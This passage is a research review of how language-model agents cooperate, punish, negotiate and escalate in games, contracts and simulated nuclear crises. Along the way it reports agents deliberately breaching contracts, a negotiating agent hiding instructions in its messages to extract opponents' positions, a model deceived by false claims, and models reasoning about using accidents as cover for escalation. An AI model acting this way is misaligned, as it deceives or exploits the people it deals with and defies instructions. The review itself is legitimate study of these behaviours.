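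Most of the persona results look more like acting. Selfish and unselfish people differed by 2 points, but chatbots playing them differed by at least 20. Models also seem to follow the popular meaning of a trait even when people with that trait behave differently. The same models can play both ruthless and saintly characters, so playing a vengeful character well is no evidence that a model was vengeful before the prompt.

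Activation steering works without an instruction in the prompt, but that doesn't rule out role-play. Zhang and colleagues derived their activation pattern from instructions to be generous or selfish, so adding it later may just produce the same role-play.

A better test would use personas that imply nothing about fairness, such as a retired bus driver who likes gardening. If the assistant role suppresses punishment, almost any other role should increase it. If the model is acting out the persona, punishment should increase only for characters who sound likely to punish. Aher and colleagues' early experiment comes close to this test because its characters had little more than names, but the researchers didn't compare the results with how the model played as itself.

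The experiment should also include the base model. If alignment training suppressed punishment, the bus driver persona should bring the aligned model's punishment rate closer to the base model's higher rate. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they made no such comparison and so can't tell whether alignment training or the original text softens greedy players.

### Agents whose owners write the prompt

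A company that deploys an AI agent usually writes its standing instructions, which often include a persona. If a persona only makes a model play a role, tests of the model's default behaviour reveal little about how the deployed agent will bargain, and the company needs to test the agent with those instructions in place.

The owner should also be specific. "Be a tough negotiator" could mean turning down a low offer or taking whatever the agent can get, so an instruction to reject anything below 30% is much clearer. Owners should still check that the agent follows the instruction, since phi4 and Ministral 3B kept cooperating in most sessions whatever persona they were given.

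If personas can release a suppressed disposition, an agent might start punishing people when nobody has asked it to. A shop that makes its agent a grumpy pirate to amuse customers might also make it quicker to walk away from a deal. A long argument with an angry customer could have a similar effect. Testing the agent with its own prompt would still help, but the shop would also have to test it in upsetting conversations and with personas that seem unrelated to bargaining.

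Developers would also need different remedies. They might be able to train out a suppressed disposition so that a pirate persona no longer brings it back. That wouldn't stop a model from acting vengeful when its owner asks it to, unless the training also made the model refuse the role.

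## Can an opponent exploit these dispositions?

Most recent models are hard to exploit by cheating openly, because they stop cooperating almost at once. An opponent can still gain by cheating at the very end of a deal, when it is too late to retaliate, or by using a stronger or specially trained model. Few recent models are unconditionally kind, which would invite exploitation.

### When does cheating pay?

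*Exploitability* is how much more an opponent earns by treating a player badly than by cooperating with it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player's P(C|C) and P(C|D), called p and q here, are enough for a rough estimate.

An opponent who always cooperates gets 3 points when the player cooperates and 0 when it doesn't. An opponent who always defects gets 5 or 1. After the first round, their average earnings per round are:

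always cooperate: 3p
always defect: 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Constant defection therefore pays better if:

q > (3p − 1) / 4

The table applies these formulas to the response rates that Affonso measured.

| Model | p | q | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.928 | 0.045 | 2.78 | 1.18 | −1.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.648 | 0.048 | 1.94 | 1.19 | −0.75 |
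| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.507 | 0.228 | 1.52 | 1.91 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.06 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.143 | 0.222 | 0.43 | 1.89 | 1.46 |

These results are only an illustration, because the rates come from ten different games pooled together, and Llama's are especially doubtful.

A positive number can mean that a model fails to reciprocate cooperation, not necessarily that it is too kind. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperates, so an opponent gains little by cooperating with it, but one who cheats gets barely more than the 1 point from mutual defection. Llama's problem is also mostly that it doesn't reciprocate cooperation. If it reciprocated cooperation as reliably as Opus 4.6 and forgave as often as it does now, an opponent would lose about 0.90 points a round by cheating it. Strong positive reciprocity protects a player because opponents who cheat lose the benefits of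 cooperation.

A reliable reciprocator can also afford some forgiveness. With a p of 0.928, Opus 4.6 could forgive up to 44.6% of defections before constant defection paid. The limit is lower against an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting. When this opponent defects, the player is responding to a cooperative move, so the opponent earns 1 + 4p on average. When it cooperates, the player is responding to a defection, so it earns 3q. Alternating beats constant cooperation if:

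q > (2p − 1) / 3

For Opus 4.6 this gives a limit of 28.5%, still far above its actual 4.5%.

Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. If its response rates there held steady, it would cooperate about 51% of the time with a constant defector and 98% of the time with a constant cooperator. With the payoffs used here, the defector would earn slightly more, 3.06 points a round compared with 2.94 for the cooperator. But those rates come from games against mostly cooperative partners, and the model would probably forgive a constant defector less often.

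The formulas leave out the first and last rounds, where even a strict reciprocator is vulnerable. O1 earned more than GPT-4o in mixed groups partly because GPT-4o started by cooperating. In a known last round, an opponent gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator.

### Extortionate and generous opponents

A clever opponent could cooperate just often enough to keep the other player cooperating while taking most of the gains. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models against four programs, two extortionate in this sense and two generous. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program.

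The harshest program cooperated 69% of the time after both players had cooperated and 54% of the time after it had defected while the model cooperated. It never cooperated after the model had defected. The most generous program always cooperated after the model had cooperated, and sometimes cooperated after the model had defected.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more each model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, and how much less it cooperated after being cheated than after mutual cooperation. (R) marks a reasoning model.

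| Model | Extra cooperation with generous programs | Drop after being cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (R) | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 7B (R) | 33 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 14 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think (R) | 2 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 | −28 |

Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more after being cheated than after mutual cooperation, and more with extortionate programs than with generous ones. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance and attribute it to instruction-tuned models in general. But they tested only two models without reasoning training, and Gemma cooperated slightly less after being cheated. Olmo, a reasoning model, cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones.

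Cooperating with an extortioner makes sense if points are all that matter. The published settings of the harshest program imply that a model that always cooperates earns about 1.91 points a round and the program 3.73. If the model always defects, both earn 1. By defecting, the model gives up 0.91 points a round and reduces the program's score by 2.73, which is close to costly punishment at a ratio of one to three. This would raise the model's score only if the opponent changed its behaviour in response, which these fixed programs couldn't do.

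Qwen3-8B stopped cooperating with extortionate programs, but perhaps not to punish them. In its written reasoning, it often worked out which move would earn more in the current round and ignored the effect on later rounds. When Jung and colleagues reminded it that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, the gap between its cooperation with generous and extortionate programs grew from 53 to 80 points. It cooperated more steadily with the generous programs and still quickly stopped cooperating with the extortionate ones. The same reminder barely changed Llama's behavior.

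### Breaking a contract after the last delivery

Business deals give an opponent more ways to cheat than a two-choice game does. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) simulates a supplier and a customer who alternate payments and deliveries under an 11-week contract. The researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves to test how well models keep contracts separately from how well they negotiate them. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol played each role against programs, including one that kept to the contract until the other side broke it and one that never paid or delivered anything.

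The models defended themselves well against the program that never kept its side of the contract. Once it had broken the contract, they broke it too in 89.5 to 100% of games, but some were slow to react. Claude Opus 5 kept buying ingredients for a customer who never paid and lost an average of 19.6, more than a third of the roughly 54 it earned from an honest customer. GPT-5.6-Sol lost nothing in the same position. Stopping deliveries also saves a supplier money, so it is weak evidence of willingness to punish.

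The models were much less reliable with honest partners. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods. This earned it about 6% more than a program that kept the contract. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6-Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. The models broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of suppliers'.

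This is close to the reverse of a generous reciprocator that is reluctant to punish. But Sajja and Zimmermann had told the models to maximise their own utility, and nothing in the game penalised a customer for keeping the last payment. When they told the models not to break contracts unprovoked, or told them they would deal with the same partner again, breaches fell to between 3 and 13% of games. The models also earned less, and as suppliers they earned much less than the rule-keeping program.

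The honest program retaliated as strictly as it could and still lost the final payment, as a more vengeful agent would have. A contract that leaves less unpaid at the end would help, as would a court or rating system that penalizes a breach afterwards.

### People and an AI that always cooperates

People seem to take advantage of an AI that cooperates whatever they do. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), 1,152 people played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, exchanging messages with their partner before choosing. The partner was either another person or a language model with one of three personas. The cooperative persona prioritized helping its partner, the selfish one considered only its own payoff, and the fair one weighed both players' interests but favored its own slightly.

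When people knew they were playing a machine, they cooperated about as much with the fair persona as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative persona, by about half a standard deviation, and less still with the selfish one. The cooperative persona almost always cooperated and never broke a promise, while the fair one occasionally broke promises.

Fear of retaliation can't explain the difference, since each game lasted one round. Participants' beliefs may help explain it. Those who played against the cooperative persona were split over whether other participants would exploit its cooperation or return it. They also rated it as more trustworthy and likeable than a person, but less intelligent. Across all the games with AIs, people cooperated more when they thought their partner was intelligent and fair.

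Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most when the AI occasionally broke its promises. But the personas differed in how they wrote as well as how they played, so the broken promises may not have been what won people's respect, and the result doesn't justify making agents lie occasionally. An agent that keeps its promises but refuses to make one-sided ones might do just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

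Some models may also take advantage of a partner's spotless record. In one-round games with anonymous choices, the reasoning models that Jung and colleagues tested sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect reputation than against partners with a slightly worse one, though the difference was small.

### Do agreeable agents concede too early?

If alignment training makes agents agreeable to everyone, they may concede in bargaining to keep the conversation pleasant, and an opponent would only have to hold out. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose this explanation for poor deals in their experiment but acknowledge they didn't test it.

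Two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preferences. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, their combined value is 400. If they split both goods evenly, it is 300, or 75% of the maximum. When two small Llama models negotiated freely, successful deals averaged 75 and 76% of the maximum, about what even splits would produce.

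When the agents split evenly, though, neither gave in to the other, and both missed a trade that would have made them better off. Each model also negotiated only with a copy of itself, so if both sides conceded too easily, neither would have gained from it. To test the explanation, an experimenter would need to compare versions of the same model from before and after preference training, each paired with an opponent that refuses to concede.

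Other bargaining experiments had mixed results. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but conceded too slowly, taking almost three rounds on average where perfectly rational players would have needed 1.25. Delay reduced the gains, so the agents kept only 66% of what was possible, compared with 96% for the rational players. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares models with people in a negotiation over a sale. People settled at $230,000, which split the gains evenly. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini drifted towards $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, whether they were buying or selling. Some models playing the seller revealed that minimum early, against their instructions. That openness looks harmful, but GPT-4o mini was also more rigid than people as a seller and still got a poor price.

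Weak strategy may explain more of this vulnerability than agreeableness does. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better deals, and that opening offers largely determined the outcome. An opponent could exploit these agents by opening with an extreme demand. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good one. A seller could exploit that by answering quickly with a mediocre offer. Agents that accept almost any ultimatum offer have a similar weakness, but this may not be a sign of agreeableness, because an agent that stops searching too soon would behave the same way.

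It is unclear whether more cooperative models demand less. Affonso reports that models demanded 32 to 51% of the total when playing each other, regardless of how much they cooperated. But in one bargaining game, Anthropic's models, which are among the most cooperative, demanded 32 to 41%, while OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Cooperation and demands may therefore be more closely related than Affonso concludes.

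#### What warmth costs

In the largest negotiation experiment, warmth had benefits as well as costs. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, and had the agents negotiate with each other about 120,000 times. Another model rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

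Warm agents reached more deals. In negotiations over several issues, where both sides could gain by trading concessions, they also earned more points overall. When only completed deals are counted, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more. That comparison probably overstates the disadvantage of warmth. If warm agents reach deals in difficult negotiations that colder agents would abandon, those deals lower their average even when a small gain is better than none. Warm agents also differ from an ultimatum proposer who gives up most of the money to avoid a rejection, because in these negotiations the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms.

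The agent that claimed the most for itself hid instructions in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then pushed them towards their limits. Opponents rated it among the worst agents to deal with. An agent that would reject every unfair offer could still lose to this method if it had already revealed the least it would accept.

These results come from instructions that people wrote for one small model, so they can't show whether alignment training costs models money.

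### A marketplace with real goods

Some field evidence suggests that ability matters more than toughness. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week buying and selling belongings for 69 of the company's employees. The agents negotiated without consulting the employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods.

Some employees had asked for a friendly negotiator and others for an aggressive one. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for asking prices, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sale prices. Aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

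The choice of model did affect prices. In parallel versions of the market, the researchers randomly gave some employees Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while in another version of the market Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

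In Affonso's games, Opus 4.5 cooperated about 70% of the time and Haiku 4.5 about 40%, yet Opus got better prices when bargaining over a bicycle. Bargaining is very different from a prisoner's dilemma, and Opus is also more capable in general. Still, any disadvantage from its cooperative disposition was too small to cancel out its greater capability.

The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 when Opus represented them and 4.06 when Haiku did, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. An owner may therefore not realise that an agent is losing money, whatever the reason.

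The participants were colleagues trading spare belongings, and every agent was a Claude model. Aggressive tactics might work better among strangers, or against models that give in more easily.

### Training a model to reciprocate

Even a capable model can lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using a game about dividing coins. In each round, the players' private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which of them values each coin at 10 points and which values it at 1. Each player sends one message and then says how many coins they want. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more have them.

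The researchers trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning to maximise its own points against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it was therefore entitled to the coins, and the large model accepted this. A single training run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

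Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't protect models either. When copies of a model trained against each other, each for its own score, they became greedy in every game and ended up with low scores. Their solution was to adapt a method called *Advantage Alignment*. A move's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces moves with a high advantage for the player who made them. Leaving out the discounting of earlier and later rounds, Advantage Alignment instead uses:

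A + β × B × R

Here A is the player's own advantage from the move, B is the other player's advantage, R is the sum of the player's own advantages in earlier rounds, and β sets the weight of the extra term. If β is 0.5, a move gives the other player an advantage of 1, and the player has been doing well, with R at 2, the extra term is +1 and training favours the helpful move. If R is −2 instead, the term is −1 and training discourages the move. The term therefore rewards helping when the player has done well and harming when it has done badly, which builds both kinds of reciprocity into the training.

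In the prisoner's dilemma, a Qwen model trained this way cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors, losing points to a defector only in the first round. The table shows average points per round in the coin game, where two fully cooperative players earn about 50 each and two greedy players earn 27.5 each.

| Player | Opponent | Player earned | Opponent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
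| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Always cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |

The greedy opponent gained almost nothing from exploiting the cooperative player, since it would also have earned about 50 by cooperating. But the cooperative player lost nearly two thirds of its points as a result. Exploitability measures how much an opponent stands to gain from exploiting a player, so it can miss how much that player loses. Against the Advantage Alignment player, a greedy opponent earned less than a cooperative one. When Piche and colleagues trained a new model to earn as much as possible against this player, the model learned to cooperate.

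The trained player also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to their 37.1. A company might like that in a negotiating agent, but it would be a fault in an assistant that deals with trusting people.

The method isn't yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy players, and all three runs with the same settings on Olmo 3 broke down. The tests covered only two-player games. Telling an untrained model to play in the style of tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two more complicated games, so such an instruction is unlikely to be an adequate substitute for training.

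## Does reluctance to punish lower the risk of conflict?

Reluctance to retaliate makes a mistake less likely to turn into a long conflict, but it makes an opponent who expects no response more likely to attack. In simulated crises between language models, two restrained players avoided a serious war, while a restrained player facing an aggressive one lost.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

Two players who both use tit-for-tat will cooperate forever unless one of them makes a mistake. Suppose Ann means to cooperate in round five but defects by accident. In round six Ben retaliates, while Ann copies Ben's last move and cooperates. In round seven Ann retaliates while Ben cooperates, and they keep alternating. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they take turns earning 5 and 0, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

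A second mistake can end the feud or make it worse. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects, both keep defecting and earn 1 point each until another mistake restarts the alternation. When mistakes are rare and random, the pair spends a quarter of the time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting:

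¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who choose at random do equally well. Rarer mistakes only delay the decline. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, about 82% of ten-round games contain no mistakes, so the problem can easily go unnoticed in short experiments.

Grim trigger, the strategy GPT-4 seemed to follow in Akata and colleagues' experiment, does even worse. One mistake leads both players to defect permanently, so they earn about 1 point a round.

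Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that people also cooperated less with a strict tit-for-tat partner when errors sometimes changed a player's intended action.

### How much forgiveness is safe?

A player can stop a feud by letting some defections pass. *Generous tit-for-tat* always repays cooperation but forgives a fraction of defections at random. If that fraction is too high, cheating starts to pay. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) gives the limit, which it credits to Per Molander, as the smaller of two numbers:

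(2R − S − T) / (R − S) and (R − P) / (T − P)

R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. When R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, the exploitability formulas say how often a player who always repays cooperation can forgive defection. The limit is 1/3 of the time against an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating, and 1/2 against one who always defects. Such a player can therefore forgive up to one defection in three without either opponent doing better than it would by always cooperating.

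At that level, a feud lasts for two retaliations on average. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, a generous pair averages about 2.97 points a round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for a strict pair.

In a 1992 simulation, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund tested whether generous players would spread through a population. They started with 99 random strategies and one that was almost exactly tit-for-tat, and strategies that scored well became more common. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, players who always defected dominated for about 100 generations. Once the defectors had few victims left, tit-for-tat spread, and by about generation 300 generous tit-for-tat had replaced it. Without the near-tit-for-tat strategy at the start, the defectors won. Sigmund compares strict retaliators to a police force that a population needs at first but later loses.

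Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found a similar pattern among simulated players that learn instead of reproducing. Each of 2,500 players kept adjusting its strategy to earn more against the others. Forgiveness collapsed at first, whether the players learned at the same speed or at different speeds. Players with the same speed all ended up defecting, while those with different speeds reached generous tit-for-tat, because slow learners kept repaying cooperation long enough to make it worthwhile for the rest.

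The safe amount of forgiveness also depends on how much a player gives up to cooperate and how much the partner gains. In Wolfe and Plotkin's game, a player who cooperates gives up c points and the partner gains b, and the player can safely forgive up to a fraction 1 − c/b of defections. If c is 1 and b is 2, the player can forgive half of all defections. If b is 5, the player can forgive 80%, because an opponent has more to lose when cooperation breaks down.

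Most of the models that Affonso tested forgave less than 10% of defections, so they probably have room to forgive more. In a very long game, two players with Claude Opus 4.6's response rates would average only about 2.0 points a round, because each would sometimes fail to repay cooperation and the other would nearly always retaliate. If they forgave 28% of defections, just below the limit for that model, they would average about 2.75. These figures are only illustrative, because the response rates come from several different games.

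### The case for retaliation

Retaliation can prevent attacks as well as answer them. A rational attacker compares what it expects to gain, g, with what retaliation would cost it, c, and the chance of retaliation, r. Attacking pays if:

g > r × c

If an attacker would gain 10 points from an attack but lose 40 if the other player retaliated, a chance of retaliation above 25% is enough to deter the attack. A player can therefore deter attacks even if it often forgives them, but not if it never retaliates.

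The attacker acts on what it believes r to be. Opponents may well know if a model is reluctant to punish, because anyone with access to the model can provoke it hundreds of times in private and count how often it retaliates. A human negotiator's limits may be hard to discover.

A related problem is that groups whose members never punish free riders may end up with more of them. The evidence from people is mixed. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 versions of a public goods game on 7,100 people. The versions came in pairs that differed only in whether players could pay to punish each other. The pairs varied in 13 other features, including group size (2 to 20 people), length (1 to 30 rounds) and whether players could talk.

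The experiment ran in two waves, the first to look for patterns and the second to check them on new versions. Efficiency is 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everyone contributes fully, and it accounts for both what players spend on punishing others and what they lose when punished.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
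| Efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment made people contribute more but left groups slightly worse off on average, although the loss in the second wave was small enough to be due to chance. The effect varied widely across the second wave's 20 versions. Punishment raised efficiency from 0.63 to 0.81 where it helped most and lowered it from 0.72 to 0.40 where it hurt most. These extremes partly reflect luck, but statistical tests showed more variation than chance alone would produce.

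Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of how punishment would affect a group. Other useful predictors included the length of the game and whether players could also reward each other. These features often interacted. For example, the extent to which longer games made punishment more effective depended on whether players could communicate.

Groups without punishment still contributed almost three quarters of their money, so cooperation can survive without it. But some of those groups could talk or hand out rewards, and a group of AI agents without those options might do worse.

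### An early wargame with a base model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same language model each run an imaginary country for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models, now several generations old, in three scenarios, with ten runs of each.

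GPT-4-Base, which had no alignment training, chose nuclear attacks for about 7% of its actions in every scenario, while the aligned GPT-4 chose none. But alignment training didn't always make a model peaceful. GPT-3.5, which was also aligned, had an average escalation score about as high as the base model's, mostly because it chose many hostile but less extreme actions.

The comparison suggests that alignment training can reduce extreme violence, but it provides little evidence about retaliation. GPT-4-Base justified one nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it", which is not a response to another country's actions. Its prompt also omitted the list of past actions to save space, although it still summarised their consequences.

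Some of the escalation in this kind of game may be erratic rather than deliberate. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of the wargame with a small Mistral model. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. Default behaviour in a wargame may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would act with different settings or instructions.

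### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how newer models respond to threats and attacks. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

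The game also included accidents, in which the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew it was unintended. This happened at least once in 86% of games. Such mistakes start cycles of retaliation between tit-for-tat players.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Games won, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
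| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. GPT-5.2's 14% represents two cases, and in both an accident turned a less extreme choice into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in its single case.

#### What restraint achieved

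In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 came closest to being a reluctant punisher. It usually said it would show restraint and then did, even while losing territory. In line with the deterrence argument, opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and GPT-5.2 lost every one of these games against another model.

GPT-5.2's restraint seemed to limit how violent a crisis became. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes when they played each other. When GPT-5.2 faced Claude, it lost, but the fighting peaked at a lower level of nuclear use. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. Each result comes from one game, but they illustrate how restraint can limit violence and still lead to defeat when the opponent is less restrained.

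The rules made restraint look worse than it might in a real crisis. Every game had a winner, so one side's gain was the other's loss, and a model that lost territory got no credit for avoiding nuclear war. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both players can do well.

GPT-5.2's restraint also disappeared when a deadline made defeat certain. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the last possible turn. Gemini had predicted only a conventional attack, because GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened. A model that seems unwilling to retaliate can therefore make war more likely by encouraging opponents to push it past a limit they don't know about.

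Payne suspects that training with human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that deadlines can overcome this reluctance, but acknowledges that outsiders can't prove it. Claude and Gemini also had alignment training, yet they were much more aggressive than GPT-5.2 in games without a deadline.

#### Threats mostly failed

Threatening retaliation didn't reliably make opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks, and after only 18% of those that involved nuclear use. The successes came mostly from players who had carried out earlier threats.

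These percentages don't measure how many attacks retaliation prevented, because they leave out opponents who were deterred from the start. Players also made more nuclear threats in games that were already going badly. A better test would run the same crisis with and without a threat and compare how often the opponent backs down.

The models also never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Some also tried to benefit from their own accidents. Claude, for example, reasoned that an unintended escalation could provide cover for a deliberate one. Forgiving accidents is harder when an opponent may use them this way.

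### When retaliation is impossible

Models may also start conflicts because they fear being attacked first. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied this in 320 games between copies of the same model. In each period, players either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

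| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players told the game lasts ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages, unknown length | 42.5% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, when the attackers had nothing to retaliate against. Victims couldn't strike back afterwards either, so fear of retaliation couldn't deter an attack. Across all versions, GPT-5 fought in 96.3% of games and Anthropic's Sonnet in 32.5%. Sonnet's restraint here was a reluctance to attack first, which is different from a reluctance to retaliate. Many wargames record only how violent a model becomes, so they don't distinguish between the two.

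Messages reduced the risk of war even though they weren't binding. Some models used them to promise restraint. GPT-5 proposed that either player should announce an attack one period in advance, but in other games it just announced that it was attacking. Talking might also help to stop feuds, since a player could explain a mistake before the other side retaliates, but only if the other side believes the explanation.

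### Do small games predict behaviour in a crisis?

Behaviour in small games seems to be a poor guide to behaviour in a crisis, judging by the models tested in both. Claude Sonnet 4, which played Forgiver in Pal and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, kept escalating in Payne's crises. Gemini 3 Flash was more consistent. It almost never cooperated right after a defection in Affonso's games, and it was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war.

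Payne sees striking parallels with the earlier tournaments he ran with Alloui-Cros, in which Google's models were ruthless and OpenAI's were cooperative. GPT-5.2 fits that pattern only without a deadline, when it is restrained. The earlier tournaments also used older models, and the Claude model was the most forgiving of the newer ones among them.

Even two conflict games can rank developers differently. In Chupilkin's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most warlike model and Anthropic's Sonnet the least. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and Claude Sonnet 4 was hawkish. The two studies may have used different model versions, but they also gave players different incentives. Chupilkin's players could both do well by keeping the peace, whereas Payne's had to win.

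*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found similar inconsistency within nuclear policy. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models on what a country should do in 151 situations. In crises, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23% of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in those crises, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

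The models recommended actual nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, while at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. Part of the difference comes from counting answers rather than games. Payne's average game had about 31 decisions, so even a 1.9% chance of nuclear use per decision would produce it in roughly 45% of games. That is still well below 95%, so the setting and the models probably matter too.

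Single answers are also unreliable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

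A direct test would put the same models through a repeated prisoner's dilemma with occasional errors and a simulated crisis with occasional accidents. If behavior in small games predicts behavior in crises, the models that forgive an unexplained defection should also respond mildly to an unexplained attack. Both tasks should have the same goal, because a model told to win a war has less reason to forgive than one told to earn points.

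### Three ways to respond to an attack

"Reluctant to punish" could describe a player who never retaliates or one who retaliates and then forgives, with very different risks. The table compares these policies with unlimited retaliation and, for reference, strict tit-for-tat. The first column shows the long-run average when two players with the same policy each make a mistake in 1% of rounds. The second shows what an opponent earns per round by always defecting, assuming no mistakes. An opponent who always cooperates would earn 3.

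| Policy | Two players with this policy | Opponent who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Never retaliate | 2.99 | 5.00 |
| Retaliate, but forgive one defection in three | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Strict tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Retaliate without limit (grim trigger) | 1.03 | 1.00 |

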